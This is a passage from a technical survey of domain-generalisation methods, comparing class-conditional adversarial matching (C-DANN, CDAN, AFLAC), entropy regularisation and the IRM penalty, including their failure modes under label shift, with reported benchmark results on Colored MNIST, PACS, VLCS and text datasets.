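where R is the label loss and V_norm is the score of the classifier for the mixtures. The encoder g and label classifier h minimise it, and the domain classifiers maximise it.

In each training step, the encoder computes the features of a minibatch. The label classifier predicts each example's class, while two domain classifiers, the one for its true class and the one for the mixtures, predict its domain. Each classifier then takes a gradient step that improves its own predictions. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifiers passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −1, so the encoder's step improves the class predictions and worsens the domain predictions. Updating all the networks in a single pass takes little compute, but the domain classifiers never quite reach the optimum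 that the derivation assumes.

### The original results

Li, Tian and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with four domains each, training on three domains and testing on the fourth. Rotated MNIST has digits turned by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, with between 80 and 160 training examples per class and domain, drawn at random so that the class proportions vary. VLCS is the set of photograph collections used to test CIDG. PACS has seven classes of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They also trained networks with only some of the domain classifiers. Averaged over the four targets, the accuracies in per cent were:

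| Training | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.73 | 67.26 | 65.27 |
| Marginal matching | 87.35 | 68.16 | 67.63 |
| Per-class domain classifiers only | 86.74 | 68.89 | 69.26 |
| Prior-normalised classifier only | 88.11 | 68.67 | 66.35 |
| Both (C-DANN) | 88.25 | 69.59 | 68.88 |

C-DANN beat ERM by 2.3 to 3.6 points and marginal matching by about 1 point. Its largest gain over ERM on a single PACS target was on sketches, from 58.52% to 64.45%. The results are encouraging, but the advantage over marginal matching is small given that the table has no error bars.

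The partial versions gave less consistent results. On Rotated MNIST, the per-class classifiers alone did worse than marginal matching, as one would expect if they overfitted the small classes. On PACS they did best, and adding the prior-normalised classifier lowered accuracy on photographs from 80.72% to 78.65%. Li, Tian and colleagues attribute the prior-normalised classifier's weak results on PACS partly to larger differences in class proportions, which is odd, since its weights are meant to remove those differences. The mixtures may also have come to match without the classes matching, for instance if sketched horses were given similar features to photographed dogs.

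### One discriminator or one per class

Separate domain classifiers need many parameters and a lot of computation. On VLCS, each has two hidden layers of 1,024 units on top of 4,096 features, or about 5 million weights, so all six have more than 30 million. Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019) reimplemented C-DANN in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, but ran it on only some of their datasets because it required so much computation. Separate classifiers also cannot share what they learn, so if one scanner makes every image brighter, each classifier has to learn this from its own class.

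A single discriminator that takes the label as an input avoids both problems. Guo and colleagues use one in IRM-ACDM, which also applies the IRM penalty. The simplest design appends a one-hot label (a vector with a 1 for the example's class and 0 elsewhere) to the features. However, a linear discriminator then gives the features the same weights for every class. If feature values are higher at hospital B than at hospital A for healthy patients and lower by the same amount for sick patients, the differences cancel and the discriminator can't detect them, at least when the classes are balanced.

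*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses the outer product of the features Z and the label vector instead of appending the label to the features. With a one-hot label, this places Z in a block of inputs reserved for its class and fills the other blocks with zeros, so even a linear discriminator has separate weights for each class. A discriminator with hidden layers can also learn interactions between features and appended labels, but it has to learn them during training, whereas the outer product builds them into the input. The disadvantage is the larger input, since 4,096 features and five classes produce 20,480 entries. When the product exceeds 4,096 entries, the method replaces it with a random projection that preserves inner products on average.

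CDAN is designed for domain adaptation, where the target has no labels, so it uses the classifier's predicted class probabilities and can give uncertain predictions less weight. In domain generalisation the true labels are available, which removes one source of error. CDAN is still used, for example in *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026).

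AFLAC, a method by Akuzawa and colleagues, removes the label from the discriminator's input, so the discriminator predicts the domain from Z alone. The encoder learns to make that prediction equal P(E | Y), which can be estimated by counting. If 80% of positive patients come from hospital A, the discriminator should assign A a probability of 0.8 when given a positive patient's features. This condition implies conditional invariance when Z determines the label exactly, but it may not otherwise. In Colored MNIST, a representation that encodes only colour would incur no penalty, because both training domains have the same proportion of red images and the same proportion of class 1 images.

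They compared the methods on a version of Rotated MNIST in which the number of examples of the digits 0 to 4 fell from 100 per class in the unrotated domain to 25 in the most rotated one. Average accuracy was 92.3% for ERM, 92.6% for marginal matching, 93.1% for C-DANN and 94.2% for AFLAC. Replacing P(E | Y) with P(E) in AFLAC, which makes it a marginal method, lowered its accuracy to 93.3%. About a point of AFLAC's advantage therefore came from taking the label into account, and the rest from other training details. On WISDM, a dataset of movement recordings from phone users, C-DANN and AFLAC both scored 84.4% and ERM scored 84.0%, a gap no larger than the standard errors.

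### Weak discriminators, oscillation and missing classes

An actual discriminator falls short of the best one, so its score is

V(D) = I(Z; E | Y) − H(E | Y) − 𝔼[KL(P(E | Z, Y) ‖ D(E | Z, Y))]

A score at chance level can mean that the features are conditionally invariant or that the discriminator is poor, and the encoder can lower the score either way. For example, the earlier feature is always −1 or 1 in one domain and always −2, 0 or 2 in the other. Its value identifies the domain with certainty, but its mean is the same in both, so a linear discriminator can do no better than chance when the two domains are equally common. Long and colleagues also warn that two distributions can differ even when the discriminator is fully confused.

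A very accurate discriminator causes a different problem. With gradient reversal, the gradient that reaches the encoder shrinks in proportion to the probability that the discriminator assigns to the wrong domains. If the domains do not overlap and the discriminator is nearly certain, the encoder receives almost no signal, even though the mismatch is then at its largest. With few examples, a large discriminator can also memorise which hospital each example came from, and the encoder then responds to chance differences between the samples.

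Training can oscillate because each network is updated against the current state of the other. Suppose positive patients' features are slightly higher at hospital B than at A. The discriminator learns to predict B from high values, and the encoder lowers B's features. When the two hospitals match, the discriminator still has its old rule, so the encoder keeps lowering B's features and they end up below A's. The discriminator then has to learn the opposite rule, and the cycle repeats. The spread of values within the class damps the oscillation if the steps are small, but a large learning rate or penalty weight can sustain it.

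Experiments on marginal matching in *Domain Generalization via Entropy Regularization* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) show this sensitivity to the weight. On PACS, ERM averaged 73.57%. Adversarial training reached 75.31% with a weight of 0.5, but 73.39% with 0.1 and 69.68% with 1. On art paintings, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.8 points at a weight of 0.5 to 3.8 at a weight of 1. Akuzawa and colleagues saw similar sensitivity and point out that it is a bigger problem in domain generalisation, because nobody can tune the weight on target data. They raised the weight gradually during training, a common precaution.

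No discriminator can help when a class is missing from a domain. If all positive patients come from hospital A, the label alone reveals the hospital, H(E | Y = 1) is zero, and the features of positive patients receive no penalty. This happens in real datasets such as WISDM, where some participants avoided jogging and climbing stairs, and the earliest ones never did the activities that the study added later. *PatchGen* (2026) has a similar limit, although it uses no discriminator. Its loss pulls examples of the same class together, but it aligns domains only when a minibatch contains examples of that class from more than one domain.

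A missing class can actively harm C-DANN. If hospital B has no positive patients, its prior-normalised mixture contains only negative patients, while hospital A's contains both groups. The domain classifier can then recognise any positive patient as coming from A, and the encoder can prevent this by making positive patients look like negative ones. Leaving the missing class out of the prior-normalised term avoids this conflict, but the class is then not matched.

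### The entropy-regularisation objection

Zhao, Gong and colleagues object that ordinary adversarial training equalises only P(Z) and leaves P(Y|Z) free to differ. They illustrate this with two artificial domains and two features, one of which has the same distribution in both domains. The combined classification and adversarial loss was lower for the changing feature (−0.34) than for the stable one (−0.16), so training would favour the wrong feature. They add that C-DANN's per-class training becomes less effective as the number of classes grows. This is plausible, because with more classes each domain classifier learns from a smaller share of the data, but their main experiments have at most ten classes and do not isolate the effect.

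Their remedy starts from the loss of the shared label classifier Q in domain s, which splits into two parts:

loss in domain s = Hₛ(Y | Z) + KL(Pₛ(Y | Z) ‖ Q(Y | Z))

The entropy is the loss that remains even with the best classifier for that domain. The divergence is the extra loss from using one classifier for all domains, and it is zero everywhere only if P(Y|Z) is the same in every domain, which is predictive invariance. Subtracting the entropy leaves only the divergence. To estimate the entropy, Zhao, Gong and colleagues train an additional label classifier in each domain, and they train the encoder to make these classifiers do worse. They also keep the marginal discriminator. If P(Z) and P(Y|Z) are both the same in every domain, so is the joint distribution, and therefore P(Z|Y).

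The joint distribution can be constant across domains only if the class proportions are too, so label shift brings back the conflict that per-class matching avoids. Zhao, Gong and colleagues deal with this by weighting the classes in the loss, which changed their PACS average only from 75.58% to 75.67%. Their entropy term also adds a second adversarial game, in which a weak domain-specific classifier gives a wrong estimate of the entropy. They found that this game could be unstable, because making the labels hard to predict works against the main task. They therefore added another label classifier for each domain and trained the encoder so that each of these also works on the other domains' features.

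Subtracting the full entropy would let an encoder that discards all information reach the minimum, at least with balanced classes, so the entropy term has to have a small weight. On PACS, that weight was 0.01. By the formula above, the entropy then still counts for 99% of its usual amount and the divergence for 100%, which is very close to ordinary classification. One would expect a small effect, and the average accuracies in per cent bear this out:

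| Dataset | ERM | Marginal adversarial training | With entropy regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 95.42 | 95.78 | 96.36 |
| Rotated CIFAR-10 | 90.51 | 92.27 | 92.53 |
| VLCS | 74.28 | 74.26 | 74.38 |
| PACS | 73.57 | 75.31 | 75.67 |
| PACS, larger network (ResNet-50) | 83.94 | 85.11 | 85.34 |

The full method improves on marginal adversarial training by 0.1 to 0.6 points, while standard deviations on single PACS targets are often around 1 point. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Domain Generalization via Entropy Regularization* (2020) called the improvement marginal on many datasets and asked how much of it came from the capacity of the extra classifiers, but raised the paper's score after the reply.

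Zhao, Gong and colleagues report 74.30% for C-DANN on VLCS, practically the same as every other method in the table, and 72.20% on PACS, below their own ERM baseline. That baseline is more than 8 points above the one in the original C-DANN experiments, a much larger difference than any gain from matching in either paper. The objection to marginal matching is sound in theory, but these experiments are weak evidence that entropy regularisation addresses it better than per-class discriminators do.

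## The IRM penalty and its relation to class-conditional matching

Entropy regularisation penalises differences in P(Y|Z) using additional label classifiers for each domain. IRM aims at the same condition, predictive invariance, but its practical form needs no additional networks.

### From a nested problem to a gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues look for an encoder g for which a single classifier h is the best possible one in every source domain at once:

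minimise R₁(h∘g) + … + Rₘ(h∘g) over g and h,
subject to Rₛ(h∘g) ≤ Rₛ(h′∘g) for every domain s and every classifier h′

For the squared loss and for cross-entropy, the best classifier depends only on the expected label given Z. The constraint therefore holds if 𝔼[Y|Z] is the same in every source domain at all values of Z that the domains share. With two classes, the expected label is the probability of class 1, so the constraint is equivalent to predictive invariance. With a continuous label, it is weaker than predictive invariance because the spread of Y around its mean can still differ between domains. The constraint does not apply to values of Z that occur in only one domain, so an encoder can evade it by mapping different domains to different values of Z.

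The problem is bilevel, with one optimisation inside another. Checking an encoder requires finding the best classifier for each domain, and this search has to be repeated at every training step because the encoder changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that measures how far the classifier h is from the best classifier in each domain.

The IRM penalty uses the gradient of each domain's risk with respect to the weights of the classifier h to measure how far h is from optimal in that domain. For a linear classifier and a convex loss, this gradient is zero exactly when h is optimal. It also behaves better than the distance between the weights of h and the best weights when the encoder multiplies a spurious feature by a small number c. As c approaches zero, the best classifier in each domain compensates with a weight proportional to 1/c, so a penalty based on distance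 grows without limit and drops only when c is exactly zero, whereas the gradient changes smoothly.

One loophole remains. Dividing the features by a large number and multiplying the classifier's weights by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the gradient small. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing the classifier, since the encoder can absorb any invertible change to it. They also show that, for linear predictors, a single number fixed at 1 can serve as the classifier. The network f then outputs the prediction directly, and w is an imaginary factor that multiplies it. This gives IRMv1:

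minimise Σₛ [Rₛ(f) + λ · (d/dw Rₛ(w·f) at w = 1)²]

Training never changes w, which only defines the derivative. Squaring a minibatch estimate of the derivative overestimates the true square on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the estimates from two separate minibatches.

### What the gradient penalty measures

Take labels 0 and 1 and the cross-entropy loss, and let f(X) be the predicted log-odds of class 1 and p(X) the corresponding probability. The derivative in domain s is then

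𝔼ₛ[f(X) · (p(X) − Y)]

A positive value means the predictions are too extreme for that domain and scaling them down would reduce its risk, while a negative value means they are too cautious. The penalty is zero when no overall rescaling would reduce the risk in any domain.

In Colored MNIST, a network that uses only colour and fits the pooled data gives each image a probability of 0.85, or log-odds of 1.73, of belonging to the class that its colour suggests. Colour is right 80% of the time in one training domain, where the derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087, and 90% of the time in the other, where the derivative is −0.087. The network is overconfident in the first domain and underconfident in the second, so the penalty is positive in both.

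A network that combines colour with shape has smaller derivatives, about 0.058 and −0.058, so its penalty is 0.0067λ. Its cross-entropy, summed over the two domains, is 0.42 lower than that of a network that uses shape alone. Dropping colour therefore lowers the objective only if the weight λ exceeds about 62.

A large penalty weight λ also makes training difficult. With labels −1 and 1 and the squared loss ½(f − Y)², the best network that uses only shape outputs 0.5 or −0.5. This network and one that always outputs 0 both have zero penalty. Halfway between them, at outputs of ±0.25, the penalty in each domain is 0.0039λ, while moving all the way from 0 to ±0.5 reduces the risk by only 0.125. When λ is in the thousands, a network whose outputs start near zero has to cross a high barrier to reach the useful solution.

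### The original result and attempts to repeat it

To examine IRM's 66.9% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues plotted P(Y = 1) against the network's output in each domain. The curves for IRM were closer together than those for ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs, where there were few examples.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original accuracy comparison gave IRM an advantage over ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's training settings arbitrarily, but for IRM they kept the settings with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test domains. Kamath and colleagues instead trained 100 networks per method with random settings, using the squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but choosing the network with the lowest training objective would have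 given a worse test loss than always outputting 0.

The optimiser also matters. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) obtained a test accuracy of 23% (standard deviation 16 points) with the usual penalty, because training often drove the outputs to zero. An augmented Lagrangian, which enforces the constraint without a very large penalty weight, raised accuracy to 66%. The 2019 result therefore showed that the idea can work with favourable tuning.

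### Predictors that satisfy IRMv1 but not IRM

The IRMv1 penalty reduces each domain to one number, whereas predictive invariance is a condition on every value of Z. Kamath and colleagues showed how far a predictor can depart from invariance without being penalised. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, the digit's preliminary label and the colour, and coded the labels as −1 and 1. The preliminary label disagreed with the final label 10% of the time in every domain. Colour disagreed with the final label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain.

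The table gives the output of each predictor in the direction of the digit's label, and its average squared loss. "Linear IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows:

| Predictor | Output if colour agrees with digit | Output if colour disagrees | Loss in training domains | Loss in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
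| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM ignores colour, but linear IRM depends on it even more than ERM does. This happens because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the first training domain, when digit and colour agree, the average label in the digit's direction is 0.946, so the output of 0.956 is slightly too high. When they disagree, the average is 0.385, so the output of 0.294 is too low. Weighted by frequency and by the size of the output, the two errors sum to zero, so rescaling all outputs by the same factor would not reduce the error.

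The same cancellation occurs at every rate of colour error, so more domains of this kind can't expose it. Let a be the output when digit and colour agree, b the output when they disagree, and q the digit's error rate. If the predictor treats the classes symmetrically, the penalty is zero in every domain in only three cases: when both outputs are zero, when a = b = 1 − 2q, and when

a + b = 1/(1 − 2q) and a² + b² = 1

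The last case is the problem, but it arises only if q is at most 0.146, because a² + b² = 1 and so a + b can't exceed √2. The original Colored MNIST, the standard test case, has q = 0.25, which would require a + b = 2, so this failure can't occur there, at least for the squared loss. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure for the logistic loss with q = 0.05.

In all three predictors in the table, the sign of the output follows the digit, so they assign the same classes and are 90% accurate in every domain. They differ only in their confidence, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not reveal the failure. Kamath and colleagues found a milder form of this failure in trained networks. With q = 0.1, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the exact solutions predict that IRMv1 should do worse.

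Huh and Baidya trace the weakness to the form of the constraint. Exact IRM requires 𝔼[Y|f] to equal the same fixed function of f in every domain. IRMv1 requires only that 𝔼[fY] equal another average, which can itself vary between domains, so two domains can both satisfy the equation with different values of 𝔼[fY].

### What solving IRM exactly would achieve

Solving the bilevel problem exactly removes the cancellation but does not always give the best predictor for an unseen domain. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two features, each of which takes the values −1, 0 and 1 and has a stable relation to the label on its own. Their joint relation to the label changes between domains, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them. A predictor that uses the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. A predictor that uses the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies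 between domains and controls how often that feature is zero and so uninformative. If θ is negative in all source domains, IRM selects the second feature, which gives a higher loss than the first in any domain where θ is positive. The risk can change because predictive invariance only requires a stable relation between the feature's value and the label, and still allows the frequency of each value to vary.

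Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider a larger family of domains, which contains every joint distribution where part of the input, X₁, has a fixed relation P(Y|X₁) to the label. They prove that the exact solution minimises the risk in the worst domain if every representation that is invariant in the sources is invariant in all domains, the sources together cover all values of X₁, Z has more dimensions than X₁, and P(Y|X₁) satisfies mild conditions.

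The two results are compatible because, in the larger family, the relation between the label and any feature outside X₁ can change freely, which rules out a competing invariant feature like the one in the counterexample. But the first condition assumes that invariance in the sources carries over to the target, which is much of what one would like to know. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that, in a linear model, IRM often does no better than ERM, for instance when there are too few domains.

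### The two conditions under Bayes' rule

For two classes, Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

P(Y=1|Z) / P(Y=0|Z) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(Z|Y=1) / P(Z|Y=0)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Predictive invariance keeps the posterior odds constant across domains, and conditional invariance keeps the likelihood ratio constant. If the class proportions are the same in every domain, the prior odds are constant too, so conditional invariance implies predictive invariance.

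The reverse implication requires equal P(Z) instead of equal P(Y). Suppose a severity score of low, medium or high means a 25%, 50% or 75% risk of disease at every hospital, so the score satisfies predictive invariance. One hospital has 10% low, 80% medium and 10% high scores, and another has 40%, 20% and 40%. Half of the patients are sick at both hospitals, so the class proportions are equal. But 15% of sick patients have a high score at the first hospital and 60% at the second, which violates conditional invariance. With equal class proportions, class-conditional matching is therefore the stricter requirement, as Arjovsky and colleagues note.

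When the class proportions change, neither condition implies the other. Colored MNIST shows this when its balance is changed in two ways. Let Z be 1 for images of the digits 5 to 9 and 0 for images of the digits 0 to 4, so that Z agrees with the final label 75% of the time.

| How the new domain arises | Share of 5-to-9 images that are in class 1 | Share of class 1 that shows 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
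| Original, balanced | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Resample the finished images so that 80% are in class 1 | 0.923 | 0.75 |
| Draw 80% of the images from the digits 5 to 9, then flip labels as before | 0.75 | 0.923 |

Resampling by class keeps P(Z|Y) fixed. The likelihood ratio for a digit from 5 to 9 is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so when the prior odds go from 1 to 4, the posterior odds go from 3 to 12, a probability of 0.923. Changing the mix of digits keeps P(Y|Z) fixed instead, and the same calculation with Y and Z exchanged gives P(Z=1|Y=1) = 0.923.

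Digit shape is a good feature in all three domains, but each penalty discourages using it in one of them. If the sources are the original and the class-resampled domain, shape satisfies conditional invariance but violates predictive invariance. Even a constant representation, which always satisfies conditional invariance, violates predictive invariance here, because P(Y|Z) is then P(Y), which differs between the domains.

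If the sources instead differ in their mix of digits, shape satisfies the IRM condition but not the matching condition. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result, assuming that the inputs take finitely many values, that a fixed rule with random label noise generates the labels, and that only P(X) changes between sources. Under these assumptions, class-conditional matching excludes every useful representation for almost all choices of P(X).

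Reweighting each source to balance its classes resolves only one of these conflicts. It turns the class-resampled domain back into the original, and shape then satisfies both conditions. In the domain with more digits from 5 to 9, the same reweighting lowers P(Y=1|Z=1) from 0.75 to 0.618, which breaks predictive invariance, and it does not restore conditional invariance.

### Why both conditions cannot hold under label shift

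The conflict is not specific to these numbers. Suppose that Z satisfies both conditions in two domains, and that every combination of a feature value and a class has positive probability in both. Choose any value z and any two classes j and k. In domain s, Bayes' rule gives

Pₛ(j) / Pₛ(k) = [Pₛ(j|z) / Pₛ(k|z)] ÷ [Pₛ(z|j) / Pₛ(z|k)]

All the probabilities on the right are positive, so the ratios are well defined. The first ratio is the same in both domains by predictive invariance, and the second is the same by conditional invariance, so the ratio on the left is also the same. This holds for every pair of classes, and the class proportions sum to 1, so P(Y) is the same in both domains. Under label shift, at least one of the two invariance conditions must therefore fail.

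The proof only works if the probabilities are positive. If Z determines the label exactly, P(Y|Z) is always 0 or 1 and does not depend on the class proportions, so both conditions can hold under label shift. The conflict is mild when Z nearly determines the label. For example, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, changing the prior odds from 1 to 4 raises the posterior probability only from 0.9990 to 0.9998. The conflict matters most when labels are noisy or inputs are ambiguous, such as early signs of a disease.

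The same conflict is well known in research on algorithmic fairness, where E is a protected group instead of a domain. If Z is a classifier's prediction or score, conditional invariance is what that field calls separation. For a yes-or-no prediction, it means equal true positive and false positive rates in every group. Predictive invariance is sufficiency, which means that a given score implies the same risk in every group. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes both fields as matching a chosen statistic across groups or domains. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) credits that paper with showing that the IRM objective can directly optimise sufficiency when the protected attribute serves as the domain. *Balancing Fairness and Robustness via Partial Invariance* (2021) also treats IRM and sufficiency as closely linked.

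The parallel also helps to explain what each condition offers a user. When only the class proportions change within each group, *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that the true and false positive rates carry over to the target. With a share π of positives in a group, its error rate there is

π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR

so one can predict it from labelled source data and an estimate of π. But a known error rate is not necessarily the lowest possible one. In the class-resampled version of Colored MNIST, predicting from the digit is still wrong 25% of the time, while putting every image in class 1 is wrong only 20% of the time. Conditional invariance makes the features transferable, but the decision threshold may still need to change.

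### Tests with balanced classes

Digit shape satisfies both predictive and conditional invariance in the original Colored MNIST, so IRM's success there is not evidence for preferring predictive invariance. Distinguishing the two would require one of the unbalanced versions above.

Huh and Baidya compared the two approaches on balanced data, using a counterpart to IRM that they call MRI. IRM keeps 𝔼[Y|f] constant across domains, while MRI keeps 𝔼[f|Y] constant, which amounts to matching the average output of each class. The practical form of MRI, MRI-v1, requires only that 𝔼[fY] be equal across domains. With balanced classes −1 and 1, 𝔼[fY] is half the gap between the two classes' average outputs.

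MRI-v1 avoids the failure that Kamath and colleagues found. In the two-bit problem with colour error rate r, 𝔼[fY] is a(1 − q − r) + b(r − q). This takes the same value at two different r only if a = b, so the predictor has to ignore colour. For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features if the domains are varied enough and outnumber those features. The guarantee requires P(Y) and the distribution of the stable features to be the same in every domain. IRM does not need this in principle.

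Their test results on Colored MNIST include a variant in which the digit is right 90% of the time instead of 75%, and colour is right 100% and 80% of the time in training. The risk is the average cross-entropy:

| Method | Original: accuracy | Original: risk | Variant: accuracy | Variant: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 1.44 | 80% | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 23% | 0.69 | 52% | 0.69 |
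| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 0.69 | 91% | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, ordinary penalty | 63% | 0.66 | 86% | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 65% | 0.64 | 90% | 0.29 |
| ERM with colour made uninformative | 74% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.24 |

A network that gives every image a probability of one half has a risk of 0.69. With the better optimiser, IRMv1 and MRI-v1 are about equally accurate, but MRI-v1 has the lower risk, particularly in the variant. This is evidence that MRI-v1 is the more reliable penalty, but not that conditional invariance is the better goal, since shape satisfies both conditions in these tests. Neither method did much better than ERM on VLCS or Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations.

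Penalties also differ in how they act as their strength increases. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) analyses a model with a single feature, whose influence on the prediction is the product of an encoder weight and a classifier weight. Penalties on differences in feature means, including the simplest form of MMD, remove a shortcut completely at a finite strength, while a penalty on feature covariances alone only shrinks it gradually. The analysis does not compare domains class by class, but a penalty on differences in class means depends on the encoder weight in the same way as a penalty on differences in overall feature means.

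### Shortcuts in text

The most systematic recent evidence for IRMv1 comes from text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether its success depends on how a shortcut arises. They used three mechanisms:

- For label-generated shortcuts, they inserted a word tied to the class before common function words such as "the" and "of". The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other.
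- For confounding, a hidden variable influenced the label and also determined the inserted word, with 1% or 10% noise.
- For selection bias, they inserted nothing but chose which texts to keep, so that a property such as length matched the class in 70% or 90% of cases.

They reversed each shortcut completely in the test domain. The tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, the topic of a news article (AG News), and whether a film description was of a thriller or a romance (IMDB). A frozen language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 features, and ERM and IRMv1 trained only a linear classifier on top. The test accuracies in per cent, with ERM first and IRMv1 second, were:

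| Shortcut | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRMv1 did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points because it gave up a shortcut that still works there.

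These gains are probably optimistic, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 by its accuracy under the reversed shortcut, which a real user could not measure. Their search over weights was also less favourable to IRMv1 under confounding than the main results, with ERM more accurate at every weight and noise level on all three datasets. This may be because the search averaged over different shortcut strengths, but IRMv1's advantage under confounding evidently depends on the set-up. The frozen encoder also limits the results, because a network that trains its encoder too has more ways to satisfy the penalty without dropping the shortcut.

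Grunenwald and colleagues then tested more natural shortcuts. They varied how strongly gender predicted profession in short biographies and reversed the association in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1. The gain was larger for professions with similar descriptions, such as physician and nurse, where the text offers fewer other clues.

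The shortcut based on actors' names in film reviews was harder to remove. With λ = 10, accuracy rose only from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, it fell to 70.4%, although the names had less influence on average. At that weight, the penalty had reversed part of the shortcut, so the model classified positive reviews more accurately when they contained the name linked to negative reviews.

The classes were equally common in every domain in the three-mechanism experiments, which matters for IRM when the label influences the text. In an appendix, Grunenwald and colleagues treat the book-review and news tasks as causal, meaning that the text determines the label, so P(Y|X) can stay fixed while the mix of texts changes. They treat the film task as anti-causal because the genre shapes the description. P(X|Y) is then the stable relation, and by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) stays fixed only if the class proportions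 do. They conclude that IRM can work on anti-causal tasks when class proportions are constant, but that label shift creates a structural difficulty for it.

The film experiment therefore does not test IRM where it should differ most from class-conditional matching. If one source had 50% thrillers and another 80%, but descriptions of each genre had the same style in both, the matching condition would still hold for the genre's own vocabulary, while the IRM condition would fail.

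## Using both penalties together

IRM and class-conditional matching penalise different features, so using both may penalise features that either one alone would miss. Guo and colleagues proposed this combination in 2021 after finding that a network can satisfy IRM by identifying each example's domain. They added class-conditional matching to prevent this.

### Domains that do not overlap

The IRM constraint applies only to values of Z that the domains share, so it has no effect when they share none. Suppose 90% of patients are positive at hospital A and 10% at hospital B, and the encoder keeps only which hospital each scan came from, which it may be able to infer from the image. Given this representation, the best classifier at both hospitals predicts a 90% risk for every patient at A and a 10% risk for every patient at B, and it is right 90% of the time. The representation is worthless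 at a third hospital, yet the IRMv1 penalty is zero, because the predicted risk equals the true share of positives at A and at B, so rescaling the predictions would not help.

This can happen even when the class proportions are the same at both hospitals. Suppose bright images are associated with disease at A and with health at B. An encoder can include both the brightness and the hospital in Z, so the classifier can use a separate rule at each hospital. No patient from A has the same Z as a patient from B, so the IRM constraint still holds even though the classifier uses the spurious feature.

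Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated some of this difficulty. In the dialogue that closes their paper, they suggest that a simple classifier, such as a linear one, might find a rule that holds in each domain and also in regions that no domain covers. A simple classifier offers little protection when the encoder is a deep network, because in IRMv1 the encoder outputs the prediction itself and can apply a different rule to each domain before the classifier is applied.

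Later work reached similar conclusions in other ways. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that, in a non-linear model, IRM can fail catastrophically unless the test data are sufficiently similar to the training data. Kamath and colleagues point out that this example relies on training domains that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorise them. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) gives the example of one domain of bird photographs and another of bird sketches. If even the ideal features of the two lie in very different parts of the representation space, IRM cannot be expected to offer any advantage. Huh and Baidya add that their alternative, MRI, also needs substantial overlap, which benchmarks such as VLCS may not provide.

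The original Colored MNIST could not expose the problem. Its two training domains have nearly the same colours, so it is hard to infer the domain from an image. Both domains also have balanced classes, so a network could not use the domain to predict the label even if it could infer the domain.

Class-conditional matching rules out a representation that identifies the domain. Among positive patients, the feature "hospital A" would be present in 100% at A and 0% at B, the largest possible mismatch. Matching also makes the features of each class overlap across domains, so IRM can compare domains at shared values of Z. Guo and colleagues summarise the case for the combination with two extreme representations. Setting Z equal to the label satisfies both conditions, while setting it equal to the domain satisfies the IRM condition but violates conditional invariance.

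The first of these extremes is a special case. When labels are noisy, no feature of the input equals the label, so the two conditions are generally incompatible under label shift. Guo and colleagues tested their method on data with both noisy labels and label shift.

### Colored MNIST plus

Guo and colleagues called their dataset Colored MNIST plus (CMNIST+). The digits 0 to 4 form class 1 and the digits 5 to 9 form class 0, and 25% of the labels are flipped. Each image is green, blue or red. A parameter ρ sets how strongly colour depends on class and domain:

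| Domain | Share in class 1 | Class | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 0.9 | 1 | ρ | (1 − ρ)/2 | (1 − ρ)/2 |
| Training domain 1 | 0.9 | 0 | (1 − ρ)/2 | (1 − ρ)/2 | ρ |
| Training domain 2 | 0.1 | 1 | (1 − ρ)/2 | ρ | (1 − ρ)/2 |
| Training domain 2 | 0.1 | 0 | (1 − ρ)/2 | (1 − ρ)/2 | ρ |
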